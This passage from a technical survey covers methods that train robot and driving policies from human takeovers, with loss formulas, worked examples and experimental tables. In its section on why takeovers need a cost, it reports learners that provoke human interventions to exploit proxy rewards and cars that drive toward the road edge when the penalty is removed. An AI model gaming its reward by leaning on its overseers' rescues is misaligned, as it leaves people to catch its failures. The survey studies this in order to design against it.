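Discarding silent steps can also make retraining unstable. When the policy trains on new takeovers, nothing in the new data holds its behaviour in place elsewhere, so it may start to fail in states it used to handle. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, therefore keep the learner's steps but give the takeovers more weight. Their method, Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), puts takeover steps in one dataset $D_I$ and silent steps in another, $D_R$, and draws equally from both to minimise

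$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a_h)\sim D_I}\,\|\pi(s)-a_h\|^2 \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a_n)\sim D_R}\,\|\pi(s)-a_n\|^2 .$$

With 100 takeover steps and 900 silent ones, each takeover step counts nine times as much as a silent one. The second term trains the policy to repeat its own actions from the silent steps. This term is close to zero for the policy that has just produced those steps, so it keeps the policy near its existing behaviour while the first term changes what it does in takeover states.

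Mandlekar and colleagues derive the rule by treating the person as the curator of a dataset. In each round, the person steps in to raise the success rate of the recorded episodes, with a penalty for moving them away from the current policy's behaviour. Behavioural cloning then fits the policy to the resulting dataset. HG-DAgger corresponds to a person who wants only the takeover steps in the dataset, which moves the data far from the policy's own behaviour. Takeovers deserve extra weight because they tend to occur at bottlenecks, such as lining up a coffee pod with its holder, where only a precise sequence of actions succeeds.

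The experiments used a simulated robot arm that operators watched in a web browser and controlled by moving a smartphone. Each operator started with 30 demonstrations and supervised three rounds. Each round added about a third as many human actions as there were in the demonstrations. The table gives the final success rates in per cent, for one operator on the threading task and three on the coffee task.

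| Method | Threading a rod through a ring | Loading a coffee machine |
|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 58.0 | 52.0 |
| Additional full demonstrations | 76.7 | 64.9 |
| HG-DAgger | 75.3 | 69.6 |
| All steps, no reweighting | 74.7 | not tested |
| IWR | 87.3 | 87.5 |

Because IWR's better policies could have led to better data, Mandlekar and colleagues applied all the training rules to the same datasets. On the threading data from the HG-DAgger runs, training on takeovers alone gave 75.3%, adding the silent steps without reweighting gave 80.0%, and IWR gave 87.3%. On the data from the IWR runs, the same three rules gave 81.3%, 86.0% and 87.3%. IWR's advantage therefore comes largely from its training rule, though how much reweighting adds to keeping the silent steps depends on the data.

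IWR also copies the mistakes that led up to each takeover, because the person had not yet objected when the learner made them. Sirius, the system in *Robot Learning on the Job*, excludes these steps. It sorts the data into demonstrations, takeovers, the 15 steps before each takeover, and all other learner steps. It then minimises

$$-\,w(c)\,\log \pi(a \mid s), \qquad w(c) = \frac{P^*(c)}{P(c)} ,$$

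where $P(c)$ is the share of class $c$ in the data and $P^*(c)$ the share that the designers want it to have. They set takeovers to 50% and pre-takeover steps to 0, leave demonstrations at their actual share, and let the other learner steps fill the remainder.

Suppose a log contains 20% demonstrations, 10% takeover steps, 5% pre-takeover steps and 65% other learner steps. The target shares are then 20%, 50%, 0% and 30%, so the weights are 1, 5, 0 and about 0.46. IWR would put the demonstrations in the same class as the learner's own steps and down-weight both.

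Sirius had success rates 8% higher in simulation and 27% higher on real robots than the earlier methods it was compared with, including IWR. Each real-robot figure comes from a single training run with 32 trials, and each task had only one human operator. In simulation, performance peaked when takeovers made up half of the weighted data, and treating pre-takeover steps like any other learner steps lowered performance. An off-policy value-learning method did worse on the same data, even with a reward for success. The data contained no failed episodes because the person had rescued every one, and value learning struggles with such narrow data.

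A weight of zero keeps the learner from copying its mistakes but doesn't teach it to avoid them. The learner can improve in those states only if takeovers or successful steps in similar states provide better actions to copy. The takeover rate does fall as Sirius retrains, but over two rounds of retraining it fell by 8.8 percentage points, compared with 23.3 for *ARMADA* (2025), a later system for several robots. ARMADA started from a higher rate because it rewinds the robot when it detects a failure.

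### Treating silence as approval

Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), the method of Spencer and colleagues, draws a conclusion from every step. The learner estimates a cost $C(s,a)$, low for good actions, and always picks the cheapest action. A threshold $B$, set to 0 in the experiments, separates acceptable actions from bad ones. The training loss depends on where a step falls in the episode:

$$\begin{aligned}
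\text{early silent step:}\quad & \max(0,\ C(s,a)-B)\\
\text{step shortly before a takeover:}\quad & \max(0,\ B-C(s,a))\\
\text{takeover step:}\quad & \lambda\sum_{a'}\max(0,\ C(s,a_h)-C(s,a'))
\end{aligned}$$

An early silent step should have a cost of at most $B$, though it need not be the lowest-cost option. A step shortly before a takeover should have a cost above $B$. In a takeover state, the intervener's action should have a lower cost than every alternative. The constant $\lambda$ balances this last requirement against the first two, and Spencer and colleagues set it to 1.

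Suppose the learner in the bend has three options and currently assigns a cost of 0.5 to the driver's left, 0.2 to its own hard right and 0.9 to a gentle left. Only the hard right has a lower cost than the driver's action, so the loss is 0.3. Training raises the cost of the hard right, lowers that of the driver's left and leaves that of the gentle left unchanged. EIL would raise the cost of any action at 0.2 in the same way, whether or not it was the proposal the driver rejected. A step just before the takeover with a cost of −0.4 would add a loss of 0.4, but an early silent step with the same cost would add nothing. As written, all three losses are also zero if every action has a cost of exactly 0, so an implementation needs a margin or a suitable starting point to avoid that useless solution.

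Labeling the silent steps restores a weaker form of the guarantee. If the losses are convex and the training procedure is no-regret, the learner does nearly as well as the best policy in its class on the combined objective of avoiding bad steps and copying recoveries. It is not guaranteed to match the expert on steps where the expert did not object. Spencer and colleagues also prove a version in which the learner receives no takeover actions, only a signal such as an emergency stop.

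The researchers tested EIL on a one-tenth-scale car that had to turn a sharp corner without hitting the walls. The car chose among 64 short manoeuvres, and the last 15 learner steps before each takeover were marked as bad. Ordinary cloning still produced collisions after 1,680 expert steps. HG-DAgger learned to avoid them with 223 expert steps and EIL with 311, although EIL had been quicker in simulation. But EIL drove more smoothly. The final HG-DAgger policy weaved, with a steering jerkiness of 0.0217, compared with 0.0135 for EIL and 0.0114 for the human driver. HG-DAgger had mostly abrupt recoveries to copy, while EIL also learned from the smooth stretches where nobody intervened.

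EIL needs a fixed list of actions to compare, which makes it awkward for continuous control. It also assumes that the person steps in whenever an action is bad, and only then. When Spencer and colleagues used a programmed expert that often scored similar-looking states very differently, both EIL and HG-DAgger learned quickly at first and then stopped improving. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) borrows EIL's division of a drive into good and bad stretches but not its training method, noting that such methods work well only if people intervene consistently.

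### Modelling the decision to step in

Unlike EIL, *MILE* treats silence as uncertain evidence. In its model of people comparing their own action with the one they expect from the robot, a takeover becomes likely once the advantage exceeds the effort of intervening, $c$. The probability of a takeover is

$$P(I=1 \mid s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_h}\Big[\Phi\big(\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\hat\pi}[\ln \pi_h(a\mid s)-\ln\pi_h(a'\mid s)]-c\big)\Big],$$

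where $\hat\pi$ is the person's expectation of the robot and $\Phi$, the cumulative normal distribution, converts the difference into a probability. The formula contains no Q-values because the model assumes that people choose actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their value. Under that assumption, a difference in log-probability equals a difference in value.

During training, the learner's own policy takes the place of $\pi_h$, and a second network represents $\hat\pi$. For continuous actions the loss is

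$$\tfrac12\,\text{BCE}\big(I,\ P(I=1\mid s)\big)\;-\;\tfrac12\,\log\pi(a_h\mid s) ,$$

with the second part applied only at takeover steps. BCE is binary cross-entropy, which is small when the model gave a high probability to what the person actually did.

With $c = 1$ and a policy that gives the driver's left a probability of 0.8 and the hard right 0.2, the formula gives a takeover probability of about 0.55 if the driver expects the hard right and about 0.13 if the driver expects the car to steer left. If the driver does not take over, the cross-entropy is 0.80 in the first case and 0.14 in the second. Training reduces the larger loss by making the hard right look less bad or by raising the estimated probability that the driver expected something else. Neither part of the loss uses the recorded proposal, which fits the assumption that people decide before they see the robot's next action.

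In four simulated tasks with 15 episodes of supervision, MILE performed best or tied for best. However, the simulated people in these tests intervened according to MILE's own model, which favours the method. A more convincing test used a real person and a real robot arm, which had to fit a block through a tight hole. MILE reached 80% success after four rounds of three episodes, while HG-DAgger, IWR and Sirius made little progress. In a study with ten participants, the model also predicted takeovers better than an ordinary classifier trained on earlier rounds. The model uses only the current state, so it cannot represent people who wait to see whether the robot recovers, as those in the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues seemed to do.

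### What cloning converges to

With enough data and a flexible enough policy, a learner trained by squared error on takeovers from one consistent intervener learns to output that person's action in the states where takeovers occurred. In the bend, that action is (−0.6, 0.8). In other states, its behaviour depends on the rest of the data. With HG-DAgger, the learner extrapolates from the demonstrations and from takeovers in similar states, while IWR and Sirius tend to preserve what it was already doing.

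If interveners disagree, a policy trained with squared error learns the average of their actions. Suppose a stopped car blocks the road, and half the drivers pass it on the left with (−0.6, 0.8) and half on the right with (0.6, 0.8). A policy that copies one group has an error of 0 on half the labels and 1.44 on the rest, an average of 0.72. Driving straight on, with (0, 0.8), has an error of only 0.36 on every label, so the policy learns to drive into the stopped car. Reweighting the labels shifts the average but doesn't remove the problem. If the left-hand passes had three times the weight, the learner would steer at −0.3, which may still not clear the car.

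A policy that outputs a probability distribution can avoid this. Sirius uses a mixture of bell curves, so it can place one peak on each side of the obstacle. When trained by log-likelihood, such a policy reproduces the interveners' actions in the proportions in which they occur in the weighted data. The likelihood does not measure how good an action is, so if three of every four takeovers in some state are clumsy, about three-quarters of the learner's actions there will be clumsy.

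HG-DAgger, IWR and Sirius share this limit because none of their losses compares the results of different actions. When *MILE* gave these methods more expert demonstrations in a simulated drawer-opening task, their success rates rose at first and then levelled off at around the expert's.

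## Preferring the takeover action to the rejected proposal

Preference methods use the rejected proposal, which HG-DAgger discards. They require only that the takeover action be better than the proposal, which can be true even when the intervener is clumsy.

### From a takeover to a loss

A takeover step with both actions on record yields a pair, in which the takeover action $a_h$ ranks above the rejected proposal $a_n$ in state $s$. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* trains on such pairs with a contrastive loss borrowed from machine translation:

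$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a_h,a_n)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\log\pi(a_h\mid s)-\beta\log\pi(a_n\mid s)\big)\Big], \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}} .$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to a difference between the two log-probabilities. The loss falls as the takeover action becomes more likely relative to the proposal.

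If the learner in the bend gives the driver's left (−0.6, 0.8) and its own hard right (0.6, 0.8) equal likelihoods, the difference is 0 and $\sigma(0)$ is one half, so the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, whatever the value of $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, the loss drops to 0.22 when the left is four times as likely as the right, and rises to 1.61 when the left is a quarter as likely.

Suppose the learner can also choose a gentle left. The table gives both losses for three possible policies, again with $\beta = 1$.

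| Policy | Driver's left | Hard right | Gentle left | Cloning loss | Preference loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.22 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 3.22 | 0.22 |

Policy A steers towards the barrier four times as often as B, but their cloning losses are equal because that loss depends only on the probability of the driver's action, which is the same for both. The preference loss differs between A and B, but it is the same for B and C, although C almost never takes the driver's action.

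A pair can also compare longer stretches of movement. In the data Wang analysed, comparing the correction with the abandoned plan point by point gave a much better estimate of the person's goal than comparing their averages. The estimate's divergence from the true goal, which is 0 at best, was 0.07 for the point-by-point comparison and 0.70 for the averages.

### Predictive Preference Learning

When a driver takes over early, the car stays out of danger, so the data contain few of the dangerous states the learner most needs to handle. Predictive Preference Learning (PPL) makes up for this shortage with predicted states.

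Every ten steps, or once a second, the learner proposes an action, and a predictor works out where the car would go if it repeated that action for $H = 10$ steps. The driver sees the predicted path as a row of dots on the screen and takes over for the next ten steps if it looks unsafe. At each takeover step, PPL stores the driver's action for cloning. It also draws a new proposal from the learner and predicts the next $L$ states if the car repeated that action, where $L$ is called the preference horizon. PPL then stores the same pair of actions, with the driver's ranked above the learner's, at the current state and at each of the $L$ predicted states.

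With $L = 4$, the value used for driving, a ten-step takeover yields 10 cloning examples and 50 pairs. In the bend, the four predicted states get progressively closer to the barrier, and the car visits none of them because the driver has already steered left. The learner minimises the preference loss, with $\beta = 0.1$, plus the ordinary cloning loss.

The predictor can be simple. In most experiments, the researchers ran the simulator forward to predict future states. Replacing the simulator with a basic model of the car's motion, which assumed that all other traffic stood still, lowered the success rate from 81% to 78%. PPL also outperformed the competing methods in driving when the researchers added noise of up to a quarter of the predicted state's magnitude.

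PPL makes a stronger assumption, that the same correction would hold throughout the horizon. Nobody observes what the driver would do in a predicted state, so PPL reuses the driver's action from the real state. It also assumes that the learner would keep repeating its proposed action, but a real learner chooses again at every step and might never reach the predicted states.

If $L$ is too long, these assumptions produce wrong labels. Suppose the road curves back to the right half a second after the takeover. Pairs from beyond that point would still rank a hard left above a hard right, which would teach the learner to leave the road. In the driving tests, success rose as $L$ increased from 2 to 4, then levelled off and eventually fell. At ten steps per second, the best horizon was 0.4 seconds. One of the robot-arm tasks used $L = 6$, so the right value depends on the task.

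**The error bound.** The paper expresses this trade-off as a limit on how far the learner's return $J(\pi_n)$ can fall below the person's, $J(\pi_h)$. Here $J$ is discounted reward, not cost as in DAgger's bound:

$$J(\pi_h)-J(\pi_n)\le\frac{U}{1-\gamma}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon+4(\beta M+\ln 2)\,\delta_{\text{pref}}}{2\beta}+\frac{\beta M^2}{8}}+2\,\delta_{\text{dist}}\right).$$

- $\delta_{\text{dist}}$ measures how far the states in the preference data differ from those the learner visits. A longer horizon should reduce it.
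- $\delta_{\text{pref}}$ measures how far the stored pairs differ from those that the person and the learner would really produce in the same states. A longer horizon increases it.
- $\epsilon$ is the learner's preference loss minus the loss that the person's own policy would have.
- $U$ is the largest difference in Q-value between two actions in one state, and $M$ the largest difference in log-probability under either policy.

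The bound explains why an intermediate $L$ works best, but it guarantees little. The gap can never exceed $U/(1-\gamma)$, so the bound is informative only when the expression in the large brackets is below 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, $M = 2$, no optimisation error and perfectly matched states, a pair error of 0.1 makes that expression 1.36. With perfect pairs it would still be 0.22, because the term $\beta M^2/8$ does not depend on the data. A smaller $\beta$ shrinks that term but magnifies the effect of any error in the pairs.

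**Results.** Five students supervised the learner in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. Further tests used trained policies instead of people. The table compares PPL with PVP, the proxy-value method, and shows in brackets the number of steps the intervener controlled.

| Task and intervener | Intervener's success | PPL | PVP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, people | 95% | 76% (2,900) | 46% (4,900) |
| Driving, trained policy | 83% | 80% (1,200) | 56% (2,500) |
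| Wiping a table, trained policy | 84% | 80% (200) | 58% (2,300) |
| Fitting a ring over a peg, trained policy | 60% | 51% (48,000) | 35% (49,000) |

In the experiment with people, each method had 10,000 training steps, which took PPL 12 minutes. ThriftyDAgger reached 45%, IWR 23%, HACO 11% and EIL 1%. Some of PPL's lead there could come from the display, which helps people step in early. The driving tests with a trained policy compare the training rules more cleanly because every method used the same takeover rule, based on the predicted path. On the ring task, PPL raised success but saved almost no expert effort.

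The researchers also tested the method with parts removed, using the trained policy as the expert driver. The full version succeeded in 81% of test drives. Success fell to 42% without the preference loss and to 4% without the cloning loss. Copying the takeover actions at the predicted states, without ranking them against any other action, gave 36%. A takeover action from a nearby state therefore seems good enough to rank above the proposal, but not good enough to copy.

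### Weighting the preference by state

A correction that helped early in training may hold the learner back once it has found something better. *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore weights the preference by a state-dependent $w(s)$ between 0 and 1. The paper calls this weight a gate, although it does not affect who controls the robot. The learner also trains by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for completing the task.

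In takeover states, the weight moves towards the target

$$\sigma\big(Q(s,a_h)-Q(s,\tilde a)\big),$$

where $\tilde a$ is a fresh action from the current learner. The target is above 0.5 while the takeover action has the higher estimated value, and below 0.5 once the learner's action has overtaken it. At steps without a takeover, training pushes the weight towards 0, so that preferences do not spread to states where nobody objected.

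With a single reward of 1, the two Q-values should differ by at most about 1, which keeps the target roughly between 0.27 and 0.73. An outdated preference therefore becomes weaker but does not disappear.

The preference loss compares distances between actions:

$$w(s)\,\big(\|\tilde a-a_h\|-\|\tilde a-a_n\|\big).$$

Before weighting, the loss is 1.2 if the learner still steers hard right in the bend, 0 if it goes straight, and −1.2 if it matches the driver. Steering further left than the driver also gives −1.2, so overshooting doesn't reduce the loss further.

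Mo and colleagues trained a real robot arm to press a bell, push a ball and move a sandbag. With OHP-RL, the arm succeeded in 100%, 70% and 68% of trials, respectively. With HG-DAgger, it succeeded in 64%, 26% and 12%. SiLRI, which combines reinforcement learning with an extra policy that imitates the takeovers, came closest to OHP-RL overall, with 100%, 46% and 66%.

The two leading methods, OHP-RL and SiLRI, performed almost equally well on the sandbag task until the operators began only moving the robot out of danger, without bringing it closer to completing the task. OHP-RL then fell to 52% and SiLRI to 30%. This is consistent with the case for learning from preferences, since a retreat can be better than a dangerous proposal and still be a poor action to copy.

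In further tests on the bell task, using a constant weight of 0.5 in every state reduced success to 76%. Keeping the weight low outside takeover states but training it towards 0.5 within them restored success to 100%, though the robot took 3.0 seconds per press instead of 2.4. Most of the benefit on this easy task seems to come from limiting where the preference applies. Without the reinforcement-learning objective for the policy, success was only 34%.

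### Preferences without pairs

Vision-language-action models are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization* that matched pairs are hard to collect for these models because a robot cannot return to an earlier state and try another action. Recording proposals in shadow mode supplies an alternative action for the same state, but not its outcome.

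Their method, HAPO, labels single actions instead. The last ten actions before a takeover count as undesirable, and all other actions, including the person's, count as desirable. The proposal at the takeover step itself plays no part. Let $r = \log[\pi(a\mid s)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)]$ measure how much more likely an action has become since the start of the training round, and let $z_0$ be an estimate of the model's average drift over that time. Training then maximises

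$$\begin{aligned}
\text{desirable action:}\quad & \lambda_D\,\sigma(r-z_0)\\
\text{undesirable action:}\quad & \lambda_U\,\sigma(z_0-r).
\end{aligned}$$

If an action has become twice as likely and $z_0$ is 0, the unweighted score is 0.67 for a desirable action and 0.33 for an undesirable one. The loss compares each action's probability with its own earlier value, so it doesn't need actions to be paired.

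These models output movements as discrete tokens, and one wrong token may shift the arm by a millimetre while another shifts it by much more. HAPO therefore converts the tokens back into movements, measures the error, and uses it to set the weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$. Desirable actions get more weight when the model is far from producing them, and undesirable actions get more when it is still close to repeating them.

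Across four simulated tasks, with 50 supervised episodes each, the original model succeeded in 40.5% of trials on average. Further training with DAgger-style cloning gave 39.0%, the Sirius weights 39.5% and HAPO 48.0%. The same kind of loss without HAPO's weights gave 43.5%. On a real task of fitting a square over a peg, HAPO raised success from 65% to 85% with 20 supervised episodes, while cloning left it at 65%. When the researchers moved the peg to new positions, HAPO reached 55% and cloning 10%. Each real-robot figure comes from only 20 trials.

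A pairwise loss did worst in the simulated comparison, at 37.0%. But Xia and colleagues created its rejected actions by adding random noise to the model's predictions, so the result is weak evidence about pairs made from real proposals. HAPO's fixed ten-step window can mislabel actions. If a person reacts quickly, the window can include good actions from before the mistake and mark them as failures. If the person reacts late, the mistake may fall outside the window and count as desirable.

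### When the ranking is wrong or barely matters

A basic preference loss doesn't depend on how much better the takeover action was. If the driver steers at −0.6 and the learner proposed −0.5, the loss at equal likelihoods is 0.69, the same as when the proposal leads into the barrier. Some takeover rules produce many pairs that differ only slightly. In *TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a programmed expert took over a simulated car when it foresaw a collision or whenever its steering differed from the learner's by more than 0.2. OHP-RL's weights partly reflect the size of the gap.

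The ranking can also be wrong, as it often seemed to be in the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues. In *PreferenceFlow*, Tang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of unreliable rankings. They used takeover pairs to train a network whose scores for actions steered an existing policy without retraining it. Steering raised average success on four insertion tasks from 69% to 90.5%, compared with 84.5% for cloning the takeovers. When they reversed pairs at random, success fell to 63.5%, below that of the unsteered policy.

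The most direct evidence on timing comes from Jiang and colleagues, who applied cloning and a preference loss to the same corrections on a real robot. In some episodes the operator used the headset preview to step in before an error, and in others the operator relied only on the robot's actual movement. The mixed condition combined two episodes with the preview and three without. Each figure is a success rate over 25 trials.

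| Corrections | Training rule | Picking up a banana | Folding a towel | Cooking a carrot | Putting a lemon in a drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With preview | Cloning | 56% | 40% | 28% | 36% |
| With preview | Preference | 56% | 68% | 52% | 40% |
| Without preview | Cloning | 56% | 48% | 24% | 20% |
| Without preview | Preference | 48% | 36% | 24% | 16% |
| Mixed | Cloning | 60% | 52% | 36% | 60% |
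| Mixed | Preference | 16% | 20% | 0% | 12% |

With the preview, the preference loss was clearly better on two tasks and at least as good on the others. Without it, the advantage disappeared. Mixing the two kinds of correction helped cloning on every task but made the preference-trained policies collapse, possibly because corrections made after an error contain recovery movements, which nothing in the preview episodes favors. Cloning can use both kinds as extra examples, whereas training on a ranking may push the policy away from movements it needs. The experiment used one small dataset per task, so the size of the collapse may not carry over, but the result is a strong reason not to pool pairs collected under different takeover rules.

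### What the rule converges to

Takeover pairs always rank the intervener's action first, so if the pairs are consistent, the preference loss alone has no minimum. It keeps falling as the ratio of the intervener's action's probability to the rejected action's probability grows, and it doesn't determine either probability. In *From Action Labels to Sets*, Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2025) similarly object that ranking two actions leaves the rest of a continuous action space largely unconstrained. They propose using each correction to define a region of acceptable actions, which further corrections narrow.

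In the bend, the missing minimum leads to overshooting. Let the learner's steering follow a bell curve with mean $m$ and a standard deviation of 0.6, with the throttle unchanged. The difference between the two log-probabilities is then

$$\frac{(0.6-m)^2-(-0.6-m)^2}{2\times 0.36}\approx-3.33\,m .$$

It grows steadily as $m$ becomes more negative, so training moves the steering past the driver's −0.6 towards full left at −1. This may help explain why PPL reached only 4% without its cloning loss. Tang and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained on rankings alone, which made their scores too unstable to use. At a steering strength low enough for the robot to run safely, the scores brought no improvement. The method worked only with extra terms that limited how steeply the scores could change and kept them nearly flat around demonstrated actions.

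Adding the cloning loss gives the learner a definite target. With one preference term, one cloning term and PPL's $\beta$ of 0.1, the combined loss in the bend is lowest at a steering of about −0.65, just beyond the driver's action. PPL's predicted states have no cloning term, so only the network's tendency to output similar actions in similar states limits the overshoot there.

TakeAD instead uses a stopping rule. Its learner chooses from a fixed set of trajectories and controls, and the loss compares the expert's action with the option the learner currently rates most likely. When these are the same, the loss is zero. One round of this preference training raised the share of test routes completed without a violation from 25.4% to 33.2%, compared with 29.8% for cloning alone and 34.9% for cloning followed by preference training.

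Both remedies lead the learner to the intervener's action or close to it. If a gentle left would have been the best way through the bend, but neither the driver nor the learner tried it there, no pair contains it, so the ranking does not train the learner to choose it.

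## Human-AI copilot optimization

Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO), a driving method by Li and colleagues, learns Q-values that rank the driver's action above the learner's during a takeover. Temporal-difference learning can then propagate these values to the steps that led up to the takeover, whereas a preference loss trains the learner only in states where the driver took over or in states predicted from them. HACO uses no task reward and starts without demonstrations. Its objective combines a proxy value that favours the driver's actions, a bonus for varied behaviour, and a penalty for causing takeovers.

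### Values from a comparison

At each takeover step, HACO minimises

$$I(s,a_n)\,\big(Q(s,a_n)-Q(s,a_h)\big),$$

which raises the Q-value of the driver's action and lowers that of the proposal. At a silent step $I$ is 0 and the term vanishes. If both actions in the bend start with a value of 0, moving the driver's left to 1 and the hard right to −1 brings the loss down to −2. Values of 10 and −10 would bring it down to −20. Like the preference loss, this term has no minimum of its own, a problem that PVP later addressed with fixed target values.

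Li and colleagues adapted the term from conservative Q-learning, which learns from recorded data. This method keeps value estimates low for actions the data do not support, because nothing in the data would correct an overestimate.

The second term is an ordinary temporal-difference update for the executed action $\hat a$, with the reward removed:

$$\big(Q(s,\hat a)-y\big)^2,\qquad y=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi_n}\big[Q(s',a')-\alpha\log\pi_n(a'\mid s')\big].$$

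The $\alpha$ term is the entropy bonus, which is larger when the learner spreads its probability over many actions. If the learner's next action has a value of 0.5 and a probability of 0.25, then with $\alpha = 0.1$ and HACO's $\gamma$ of 0.99, the target is 0.63, compared with 0.50 without the bonus. The bonus encourages the learner to try different actions within the range the driver permits. Without it, the learner might seldom reach the states with high proxy values, and those values could not spread to earlier steps.

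At a takeover step, the comparison term and the temporal-difference term both act on the value $Q$ of the driver's action. For a fixed target $y$, their sum is $(Q-y)^2 - Q$ plus terms that don't involve this action, and it is smallest at $Q = y + 0.5$. The comparison therefore has the same effect on the driver's action as adding 0.5 to its reward. The rejected proposal has no temporal-difference target, so the comparison term keeps pushing its value down, and only the network's tendency to give similar actions similar values limits how far it falls.

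To see what these values represent, Li and colleagues manually placed a trained car at many positions in four road scenes and plotted the value of the action it chose at each one. Values were low around traffic cones and close to a merging vehicle. In one scene the car could pass another vehicle on either side, but the values were much higher on the right, matching the human preference for passing on that side. The plots are illustrations and don't measure how often the values are right.

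### Why takeovers need a cost

A learner that only maximises the proxy value can learn to provoke takeovers. Suppose the car enters a bend too fast and the human driver steers it to safety. The logged sequence ends well only because the driver intervened. Values learned from such sequences reflect how the learner and driver perform together, so they are too high for the learner driving alone, which would hit the barrier after entering the bend at that speed.

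The loss makes this worse, because takeover steps add value and uneventful driving adds only the entropy bonus. Once the learner's policy gives some probability to the driver's action in takeover states, temporal-difference learning passes the extra value back to the steps that led there. It also passes back the low value of the rejected action, but only while the policy still gives that action some probability. The resulting behaviour can look like deliberate abuse of the driver's help, but maximising a misleading value is enough to produce it.

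When Li and colleagues removed the penalty for takeovers, the trained car drove straight towards the edge of the road and completed none of its test drives, compared with 83% for the full method. That test was a single run. *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) provides stronger evidence from EGPO, HACO's predecessor, in which an expert policy takes over during training. EGPO limits how often takeovers may occur in an episode. Without the limit, the car again drove towards the edge of the road, and its success rate fell from 85% to 0% in an experiment repeated five times. EGPO had a task reward, so the problem isn't limited to proxy values. The learner could collect a high reward while the expert protected it and still be unable to drive alone.

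Rewarding takeovers directly has the same effect, as in Peng and colleagues' preliminary PVP experiment with +1 rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an endless takeover would be worth 100, compared with 0 for driving perfectly without help.

HACO therefore learns a second value function for the expected future cost of takeovers:

$$Q^{\text{int}}(s_t,a_t)=C(s_t,a_t)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi_n}\big[Q^{\text{int}}(s_{t+1},a')\big],$$

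where $C$ is the cost charged at a takeover. The learner's policy then maximises

$$Q(s,a_n)-\alpha\log\pi_n(a_n\mid s)-Q^{\text{int}}(s,a_n).$$

Suppose rushing towards the bend has a proxy value of 1.2 but leads to a takeover ten steps later, with a cost of 0.72. Discounting reduces that cost to 0.65, so rushing has a net value of 0.55. If slowing down early has a proxy value of 0.8 and leads to no takeover, it is the better choice. Without the second value function, the learner would rush because it would compare only the proxy values.

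The cost reflects the driver's objection, not the harm prevented, so the hard right turn gets the same cost whether the car would have hit a concrete barrier or run onto grass.

Designers must also decide how heavily to weigh takeovers. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) varied the takeover penalty when training a simulated running robot. Larger penalties made the trained policy safer but reduced its return. HACO subtracts the takeover cost from the proxy value, weighting the two equally. Because the proxy value has no fixed scale, the same cost may matter much more in one training run than in another.

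### The cosine cost

Li and colleagues set the cost according to the angle between the proposed action and the driver's:

$$C(s,a_n)=1-\frac{a_n^{\top}a_h}{\|a_n\|\,\|a_h\|}.$$

The cost ranges from 0, when the two actions point in the same direction, to 2, when they point in opposite directions. In the bend, both actions have length 1 and their dot product is $0.6\times(-0.6)+0.8\times0.8=0.28$, so the cost is $1-0.28=0.72$. The table compares this with other pairs of actions, each written as (steering, throttle), where negative throttle means braking.

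| Learner proposes | Driver does | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hard right, (0.6, 0.8) | Hard left, (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.72 |
| Moderate left, (−0.3, 0.8) | Hard left, (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.04 |
| Full throttle, (0, 1) | Gentle throttle, (0, 0.2) | 0 |
| Slight throttle, (0, 0.1) | Slight braking, (0, −0.1) | 2 |

The third and fourth rows show a weakness. Full throttle has zero cost when the driver would have used a fifth of it, even though that difference could decide whether the car stays on the road. Slight throttle and slight braking are close together, but the mismatch gets the maximum cost. The cost is also undefined if either action is (0, 0), so an implementation has to treat coasting as a special case.

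HACO applies its cost only at the first step of each takeover and sets it to 0 for the remaining steps. Li and colleagues reason that the agent's first proposal prompted the driver to act. After that, the car is in states that the driver's actions produced. *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving* (2021) restricts its penalty to the same step for a similar reason. If HACO applied a cost of 0.72 at every step of a ten-step takeover, the discounted total would be about 6.9, and a mistake would incur a larger penalty simply because the driver kept control for longer. *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), a later driving method, adopts both the cosine cost and the first-step rule.

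The rule still depends on the driver's timing, because the agent may already be proposing a correction when the driver takes over late. The cosine cost penalises such a proposal only lightly if it is close to the driver's action. For example, a moderate left receives a cost of only 0.04 when the driver steers hard left. A constant cost of 1 would penalise the correction as heavily as the original mistake.

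When Li and colleagues replaced the cosine cost with a constant cost of +1, the trained car stayed at its starting point in the tests. They attribute this to mistimed takeovers, which penalised correct actions and kept the car from learning to drive. Standing still would then be an easy way to avoid penalties. The explanation is plausible, but they ran the experiment only once and did not measure how many takeovers were late.

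A different remedy is to spread a small penalty over the steps before the takeover. *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) does this for a robot arm that learns corrections to an existing policy. Counting back from the takeover, it subtracts 0.05, 0.03 and 0.018 from the rewards of the three preceding steps. Only the first two takeovers in an episode are penalized, so the penalties stay small compared with the reward of 10 for success.

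On an easy peg-insertion task, the full Res-HIL method reached 100% success in 8 minutes. Without the takeover penalty, it reached 92% in 30 minutes and needed human help throughout. The policy did not collapse as HACO's did, probably because Res-HIL also has a task reward and copies the operator's actions. Removing the copying reduced success to 20%.

### Results in simulated driving

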